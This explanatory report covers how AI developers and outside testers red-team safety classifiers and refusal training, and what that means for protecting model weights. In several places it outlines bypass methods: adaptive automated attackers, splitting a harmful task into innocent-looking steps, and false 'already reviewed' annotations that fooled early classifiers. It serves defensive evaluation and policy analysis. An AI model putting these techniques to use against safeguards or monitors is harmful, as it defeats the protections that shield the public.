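# Red-teaming the safeguards on AI models: how thoroughly it is done, and what it says about securing weights, improving safeguards and building new ones

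## What does red-teaming an AI safeguard mean, and what are the three choices it bears on?

Companies that build large AI models put safeguards on their strongest ones. These are technical or procedural measures meant to stop users from getting help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. In red-teaming, people or programs working for the defender attack the safeguards to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The findings bear on how a developer should divide its limited staff, time and computing power among guarding the model itself against theft, improving the safeguards it already has, and developing new kinds.

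The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against an enemy "red team". Computer security later borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network for its owner. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave this history in 2025 and added that the word has a fuzzier meaning in AI than in either older field. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work grew after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and of Microsoft's own Bing Chat in February 2023. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products.

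### The path of one harmful request

Suppose someone opens an account with an AI company and asks its model for a program that would lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. Developers use different safeguards and run some of them in a different order, but on a strong commercial model in 2026, the request would typically meet the following safeguards.

Account checks come first. A developer may turn away users from certain countries, ask for proof of identity, or reserve some abilities for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everybody and has strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones, and only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical model weights, the numbers learned in training that make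 up a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also adjusts the model's behaviour to the account. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

If the account is not flagged, the request goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks what looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company writes rules that sort uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted, generates artificial conversations of each kind, and trains its classifiers on them.

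Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and sometimes block harmless ones. A blocked harmless request is a false positive, and developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and when they were, an older and weaker model answered instead.

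When the input classifier misses the ransomware request, the main model receives it and should refuse. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline, then rewarding the kind of answer that human raters or other AI systems prefer. This training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, states this limit explicitly in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

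If the model still complies, an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. This helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply.

Slower systems review stored conversations afterwards. Because no user is waiting, they can spend more computing power on each conversation, and they can connect requests that look harmless individually, but they run too late to stop the first answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to allow this kind of review. A developer that finds misuse in the records can close the account and use the conversation to retrain its classifiers.

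Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It has several imperfect layers, and an attacker must defeat all of them. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their errors are independent, the pair misses one in a hundred, but if the same disguise fools both, the pair still misses one in ten. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for safeguards with unrelated weaknesses. Testers have to attack the full stack to find out whether the weaknesses are unrelated, because a list of the layers doesn't show this.

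### Jailbreaks and what they are worth

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A trivial jailbreak unblocks something that was blocked only as a safety margin and that the developer would have been content to allow. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or computer intrusion.

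Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of several companies' models, counts a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain of misuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, under a stated scoring rule. Anthropic has used a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present". A prompt that works on 80% of biology requests and on nothing else would meet the first definition and arguably fail the second, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the definition used.

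Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. Making a biological weapon is long, difficult work and much can go wrong, so an attacker would need reliable help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore aimed its 2025 safeguards at universal jailbreaks rather than at blocking single facts that anyone can look up.

A jailbreak also matters only to the extent that it gives uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools and information already available. Uplift can be small because the jailbreak itself makes the model's answers worse, which Anthropic has seen in its own red-teaming. It can also shrink over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same output would not help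 an attacker today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

People use "red-teaming" for two quite different tests. A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, while a safeguard test measures whether the safeguards work when somebody tries to get past them. CSET found the boundary between the two particularly unclear.

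Anthropic's September 2026 model illustrates the difference, because the company ran both kinds of test on the same weights. For a capability test, it gave Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, a collection of known crashes in an older version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks on a stripped-down copy of part of the browser. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. This result measures what an attacker could gain if every safeguard failed, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get the same help from Fable 5.1.

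For that, the company tested Fable 5.1's safeguards in two further ways. Coverage tests check whether the classifiers catch undisguised harmful requests. Robustness tests add an attacker. In one of them, the attacker is a language model without safeguards that may call the guarded model up to 400 times. It is notified when a classifier blocks it, then goes back to an earlier point in the conversation and tries something else. This attack is adaptive because it changes in response to the target, unlike a static attack, which is fixed in advance.

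Confusing coverage with robustness leads to wrong conclusions. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift in cyberattacks beyond an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fire consistently across Anthropic's capability tests and the older model then takes over. This argument is sound for users who ask openly, but for users who disguise what they want, it depends on the robustness results.

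A safeguard test can also cover less than its name suggests. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at release in September 2026, come from attacks on the main model without the classifiers that protect the public product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that this test "only measures one layer of robustness". A poor score might therefore overstate the danger to the public, and no score on this test shows how well the classifiers work.

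The results of the two kinds of test still need to be interpreted together. If a red team fails to get a working attack out of a guarded model, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may simply be unable to write one. CSET suggests also giving testers an unguarded version for comparison. Both results then go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers begin this argument by stating what the safeguards must prevent and which threat actors they have in mind. A threat actor is a type of attacker, described by skill, money, time and aim, from a lone novice to a state.

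### Three places to put the effort

Securing the weights means keeping anyone from copying the model. Anthropic's security measures of May 2025 include a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights fill an enormous file, the limit makes them slow to steal. Copying a one-terabyte file at one megabyte per second, for example, would take more than eleven days, and Anthropic can block the traffic if it detects unusual bandwidth use. The company also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and that access expires automatically.

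Improving an existing safeguard usually means training it to block an attack that has worked. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from looking for. The finding led to the model's suspension for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a better classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

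A new kind of safeguard works on a different principle from those already in place. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything that appears related to cybersecurity to a full classifier, and the decision to block depends on both results. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra. Other candidates apply earlier in the process, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

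### Why one test says little about another

A customer trying to jailbreak a model through the developer's own service must get past account checks, classifiers and monitoring. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model on other computers without any of these layers. The copied model is still trained to refuse, but this gives little protection because the thief can probably remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the thief chooses. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, lack the same layers of protection from the day of release, and Anthropic concedes that its red-teaming requirement may be impossible to meet for a model whose weights are public.

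If a red team spends months on the ransomware request without success, the developer learns something about its classifiers but not whether an intruder could use a stolen laptop to reach the weights. Other specialists test that, such as the penetration testers Anthropic hires to stage break-ins against its infrastructure, and the AI Security Institute excludes model theft from its guidance on safeguards. Penetration tests, in turn, don't show whether safeguards work, because a paying customer with a universal jailbreak can misuse a model even if its weights are perfectly secure.

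The attackers differ as well. A novice can try prompts but has no prospect of breaking into a data centre, while a state may be able to do both and will presumably choose whichever is easier. Anthropic designed its 2025 weight protections against criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, and left the most capable state attackers out of scope. How high to set that level of security is a separate question.

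Some evidence bears on more than one of the three choices. A capability test is relevant whichever route an attacker takes, because it measures what the model could help them do once they had access. Whether a new safeguard also protects against theft depends on where it sits. A thief leaves an activation probe behind, but filtering the training data changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy also lacks the dangerous knowledge. The filter may remove useful biology along with the harmful part, and the model may still infer some of what is missing. To learn whether such a safeguard would survive theft, testers would have to retrain the model as a thief would, which an ordinary jailbreak test does not involve.

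None of the three choices helps against a model that another developer has built. The Frontier Model Forum expects that, as training gets cheaper, other developers may reach the same abilities without adding any safeguards. For that case, it points to defences outside the AI companies, such as controls on physical materials and supply chains.

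## How is a safeguard tested before a model is released?

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a five-step procedure for testing safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the ones it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and decides whether all of this is enough. Red-teaming is part of the third step, gathering evidence. The procedure is a recommendation, but Anthropic arranged its 2025 safeguards report in much the same order, from a threat model to a safeguards plan and then to an analysis of how well the safeguards work.

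### Deciding what to test

A usage policy typically prohibits using the model for, say, malicious cyberattacks. A red team can't test a rule like that, so AISI asks developers to turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The requirement should also name the threat actors and any assumptions. For example, if safeguards are required to stop a novice who has one week and $500, they may still meet that requirement even if a team of specialists breaks them in two months.

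The choice of requirement also determines which requests the safeguards target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team described one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak on the biological requests its safeguards targeted, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards in three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards stop threat actors from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective as attacks change. AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not every reader of the plan needs to see them.

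The list should be specific to a product, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards in different places. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment rather than once per model. It also notes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out other items on the list, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

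For the third step, AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming of the whole stack or of single parts, static tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or to assess the developer's. Static tests are easy to run and make models easy to compare, but they only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is why Microsoft's red team leaves such benchmarks to other teams and spends its time on harms specific to a product or new to the field.

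### A protocol in detail

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it red-teams its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original protocol, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a revised one that Anthropic used on later versions of the system.

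The original test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, which hosts such programmes. About 800 people applied. A Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

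Every tester received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic had chosen so that the questions revealed nothing dangerous. Testers had to find one technique that would get the model to answer all ten. A fixed set makes reports comparable and lets evaluators measure how universal a technique is by counting the questions it gets answered, but the result depends on which questions are in the set. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

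To decide what counts as an answer, Anthropic first put the questions to an unguarded version of the model, trained to be helpful and never to refuse. A language model used the replies to write a rubric for each question, listing the key information a full answer would contain. Another language model then counted how many items on the rubric a tester's answer matched. The answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. For example, if the unguarded model averaged ten points out of twelve, five points would be enough.

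This standard is generous to the attacker, which makes a failure to meet it on all ten questions more significant and a pass less so. In most of the highest-scoring reports, testers had either reworded the questions to sound harmless or obtained very long answers that gained points through their length. Anthropic's staff read these answers and judged many of them much less useful than the rubric scores implied. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been the weakest part of the system and that testers had naturally targeted it.

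Pay rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit a report once, after hearing which of their answers had passed. They also knew the general design of the system. A real attacker would usually have less information and, without expert knowledge, couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. But an answer needed only half of the unguarded model's detail to earn money, so testers had little reason to seek the rest. The revised protocol adds a bonus for each answer that reaches 75% of that detail, and shifts the rewards from narrow findings towards universal ones.

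| | Original protocol (Sharma and colleagues) | Revised protocol, final system (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions | 10 | 8 |
| Score needed for a pass | Half of the unguarded model's | Half of the unguarded model's |
| Highest reward | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Main measure | Questions answered per report | High-risk finds per thousand queries |

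The hours in the table are estimates from usage logs. For the original test, Anthropic divided time into equal intervals and added up those in which a tester sent at least one query. It set the interval length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 testers had reported in a survey. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why the paper's title and abstract use the more cautious "thousands" and "over 3,000". Even these figures may be too high, since people tend to overstate how long they have worked. The revised protocol uses five-minute intervals, so a tester who sends one query and then thinks for half an hour is counted as working for five minutes. The totals for the two tests therefore probably don't measure quite the same thing.

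Because different versions of the classifiers received different amounts of attention from testers, Cunningham and colleagues mainly report the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. They count queries only from users who had more than 5% of theirs refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This filter might also exclude a very skilled tester who rarely set off the classifiers. On the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, so one more would have doubled the rate. Queries also vary in the effort behind them, since a person may spend an afternoon thinking of one while a script sends thousands.

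The protocol also revealed a flaw outside the classifiers, which testing the output classifier alone would have missed. A programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly, word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report in the original test look like it contained a universal jailbreak.

### Who does the attacking

The result of a test can depend on who does the testing. When Anthropic tested an intermediate version of these classifiers, no bounty hunter reported a jailbreak that got answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

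**In-house staff** know the product and can test it repeatedly while it is still changing. Microsoft's team starts from the harm a particular product could cause and works backwards to how an attacker might cause it, since the same model poses different dangers as a writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patients' records. The choice of tests also depends on the model's abilities. For instance, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded attacks. A larger model may be easier to jailbreak because it follows instructions more faithfully.

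Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple attacks often work as well as elaborate mathematical ones, or better, and that real attackers prefer them. They also found that the weakness is often outside the model. One AI video service, for example, had a well-known type of security hole, unrelated to AI, in an outdated component. Microsoft's red team looks for such problems but leaves the fixes to the product teams.

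But an in-house team can lack expert knowledge. Microsoft found that language models could recognise hate speech in another model's answers well enough, but could not reliably judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it brought in specialists. An in-house team may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the safeguard, which is one argument for using outsiders.

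**Contractors and outside experts** fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's safeguards staff work with external specialists to test policy areas in depth, which it calls policy vulnerability testing. A virologist can judge whether an answer would really help somebody in a laboratory, which Anthropic's rubric could not do reliably, but may not be especially good at getting past a classifier. The reverse is true of professional red-teamers, so a developer that hires only one of the two will probably either miss attacks or misjudge how much they would help an attacker.

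**Public bounties** produce many different attacks because they draw on many more people, with more varied habits, than any developer could employ, but their rules keep the search narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only the desktop version of its coding tool Codex and offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt answered all five biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. This rule excludes attacks that need several rounds of conversation, however dangerous they may be. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion, but Anthropic's sliding scale gives testers more reason to report them.

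These programmes are also only partly public, since both companies select testers by application and require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Secrecy keeps effective attacks out of circulation, but it also means that outsiders can't check which reports a company rejected and why. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* makes this complaint about OpenAI's programme.

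**Government institutes** have fewer testers, but those testers can work with a developer for months and may know things the developer doesn't. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions. The agency prepared the list so that the company could see it without access to more highly classified material. Anthropic then ran hundreds of artificial prompts through the classifier, and the agency checked the results.

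AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have attacked the Constitutional Classifiers before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), public bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. In response to one universal jailbreak the government testers found, Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than just blocking the attack. The cooperation is voluntary, so what the government testers can examine depends on the developers.

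**Automated attackers** can repeat a test as often as needed, which matters because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. They can also run exactly the same test on several models. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran its attacks under identical conditions on four companies' models and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it didn't adjust its attacks after each refusal. Cunningham and colleagues add that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests may end up with safeguards tuned to those tests.

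Adaptive automated attacks are more powerful, especially when experts run them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers, after a model refused their requests, used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

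### What testers know

Anthropic gave the two government institutes early versions of the safeguards, documents on their design and known weaknesses, and copies of the model with protection ranging from none to full. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected copy and then adapt it to one layer of defence after another. They could also see the classifier's score for each attempt, so they could tell whether a small change brought the attack closer to getting through, whereas an ordinary user finds out only that a message was blocked. AISI has said that its tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from this kind of access.

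Such access makes a test harder for the safeguard to pass. If experts with scores and design documents fail to break it, an outsider with neither will probably find it hard to break too. If they succeed, the developer learns that a weakness exists, but not how long an outsider would need to find it.

Which version is tested matters as much. In its original bounty, Anthropic set the classifiers so strictly that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues later built much less restrictive versions and tested them with automated attacks, but the bounty hunters, who found no universal jailbreak, had attacked only the strict version.

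### How instructions steer the search

Testers also respond to what the organiser asks them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from a request to make the AI behave badly to a detailed list of harms. Some did not specify what would count as harmful.

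The researchers then measured how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI, and had a language model rewrite each for three types of harm: physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy. Each type had a broad version, a narrower one and one that named a specific harm, which made 45 sets of instructions. One model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

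Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with intermediate ones and 17.3% with specific ones, but the pattern varied by type of harm. For physical harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, from 14.6% to 12.5%. On the largest target model, it fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with specific ones. One likely reason is that naming a notorious physical danger triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. For psychological harm, success fell from 20.7% with broad instructions to 16.0% with intermediate ones, then rose to 22.7% with specific ones.

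Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). Instructions that defined harm explicitly did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These two results are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers compared five existing texts, which differ in many other ways, instead of adding or removing examples and definitions themselves. Medium-length instructions also did worse than short or long ones.

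In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Both effects are modest and close in size, so when a red team reports few harms of one kind, that finding may reflect its instructions almost as much as the model. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions, or at least the main features where publishing them in full would be risky.

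All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, and people may respond differently. But Anthropic's human testers also wrote better reports when it gave them example questions with the matching rubrics.

### Testing again, and deciding

A safeguard that passes before release can fail later, when somebody invents a new attack. AISI's fourth step is therefore a plan for regular reassessment. Anthropic's bounty now runs continuously and gives accepted testers a free copy of its latest model with the current classifiers. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that the company's biology programme would also become permanent, with the top reward doubled to $50,000.

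Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of red-teaming and repair, because fixing one weakness can introduce another that only a further attack will reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work ever to end. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

In the fifth step, the developer combines the test results and the reassessment plan into a written argument that the safeguards meet the requirements from step one and will continue to meet them. AISI wants outside reviewers to criticise this document and suggests publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up from May 2025, presents an example of such an argument, known as a safety case. In it, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then puts that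 estimate into a quantitative model of the uplift an attacker could still get.

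## How much testing do developers do, and who checks it?

A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, or that safeguards prevent people from misusing any it has. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), the leading AI companies relied on the first argument until spring 2025. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each switched to the second for biology, saying that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Since then, the case for releasing these models has depended on their safeguards, so gaps in safeguard testing weaken it.

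### The evidence in 2025

Stein-Perlman compared what the four companies had published and thought that Anthropic, and to a lesser degree OpenAI, had outlined a reasonable plan built around classifiers and given decent evidence that the safeguards were hard to break. Anthropic reported separately on human attacks against earlier versions of its classifiers and on tests of the version it was about to release. Stein-Perlman still didn't think either company had made a complete safety case.

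Google DeepMind published almost nothing about the safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so readers couldn't tell whether its classifiers blocked harmful answers or how reliably. xAI announced "filters" against chemical and biological misuse but didn't explain what they were. It also reported that, even without the filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model didn't refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, though he acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

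He judged that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". That would include Meta and the Chinese developers, though he didn't discuss them individually. Hours of red-teaming would be an awkward measure for some of them anyway, because Meta's Llama models and many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. For these models, it matters more whether retraining brings back what the developer tried to remove.

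Stein-Perlman also noted that some companies' safeguards looked adequate when switched on, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they were always on. A year later, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and presumably better known to the company, which limits the danger. But red teams attack classifiers that are running, so they would probably have missed this lapse, and somebody has to check separately where the safeguards are active.

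### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in September 2026

Both companies now depend on safeguards more heavily than they did in 2025. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its own framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It then concluded that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

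The two companies gave these accounts of how they had attacked the safeguards:

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cybersecurity (biological safeguards carried over from Fable 5) | Cybersecurity and biology |
| Outside testers | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | SecureBio and four private firms (names undisclosed) |
| Outside effort | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests. 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts, hours undisclosed. Gray Swan: hours undisclosed | Undisclosed |
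| In-house effort | Automated attacker with up to 400 calls, eight runs per model; staff hours undisclosed | At least 200,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks; staff hours undisclosed |
| Findings | 11 candidate breaks, no universal jailbreak | In-house: new cyber jailbreaks, number undisclosed. Four firms: none that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| Fixes | None reported | Mitigations for the new jailbreaks, details undisclosed |

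In November, Anthropic announced an upgraded version of its model, again with strong safeguards in both domains (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours are equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a little over eight days. That is a minimum, because OpenAI measured only part of its programme and counted the computing power used by the model under attack but not by the models attacking it. The figure also doesn't measure how much human thought went into the attacks.

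Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours testing, far less than the estimated 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first classifier bounty or the thousands of hours spent testing Fable 5. It made about one request every 41 seconds, so software presumably sent many of them. But Trajectory Labs was repeating tasks that Anthropic had used on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. A fairly short test can show whether a new model does worse than its predecessors on the same tasks, though it is less likely to find a new kind of attack.

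### What the testers found

In each of Trajectory Labs' tasks, testers tried to reproduce an attack on a publicly documented software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one candidate break as permitted work because the model had only found and repaired the flaw.

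In the other ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational and did not reveal the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1. Whenever the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers got one only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

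Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Its case that these sessions gave little uplift depends heavily on this expectation, but it gives no test result to support it. Testers could check it by giving the weaker model the same four tasks on its own. OpenAI's threat model also covers the underlying problem of users combining individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products.

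The other two contractors found less. 10a Labs couldn't get anything from Fable 5.1 that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade, trained on red-teaming strategies that included some people had used in Gray Swan's public competitions. In tests on 24 code files with known flaws, Shade got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic permits. It didn't get the model to produce a working attack. Shade also tried to extract answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two, both dual-use.

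OpenAI's in-house team tested Astra with known jailbreaks, variations on them and a search for new ones. It measured the results with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. None of the known cyber jailbreaks or their variations led to a successful attack by OpenAI's criteria. The search for new techniques found other jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them against adapted attacks.

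The four private firms reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid and preserve the model's abilities, which OpenAI checked on ExploitBench. The firms may still have found weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that got past the safeguards but left the model too impaired to be useful.

The in-house attackers could see Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. The outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Only the in-house team reported new jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks the extra visibility made them easier to find. But the in-house team may also have had far more computing power, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it judged both sets of findings by the same criteria.

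SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, tested how well Astra's safeguards separated harmful biology requests from harmless ones. The test did not measure how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. They refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests therefore got an answer, although such answers vary in how dangerous they are. The safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

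### Who judges the results

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself. It also brings in outside evaluators and uses their findings in its decisions about risk and release. But for both Fable 5.1 and Astra, the developer published the contractors' jailbreak results and set the rules for what counted as a break. Anthropic's reasons for dismissing the 11 candidate breaks are detailed and mostly convincing, but readers have only its description of the transcripts.

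SecureBio's and Gray Swan's tests were more independent in one respect, because SecureBio decided which requests the safeguards should refuse and Gray Swan wrote its own tasks. If a developer chooses both the tasks and the pass mark, anything it overlooks can affect both.

The British and American government institutes have found problems that Anthropic had missed. For example, false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the text, could completely evade Anthropic's early classifiers, a weakness the company then patched. The developer still largely controls the publication of such findings, but a government agency depends less on the developer for income than a contractor does.

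Anthropic is also automating more of its red-teaming. In October 2026, it said it had reached its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of a January 2027 deadline. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and decided that the goal had been met, so outside testing is still needed as a check.

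### How much outsiders get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that developers give outside evaluators, based on public evaluation reports, standards, research literature and discussions with experts. The paper is about capability tests, but most of its points also apply to tests of safeguards.

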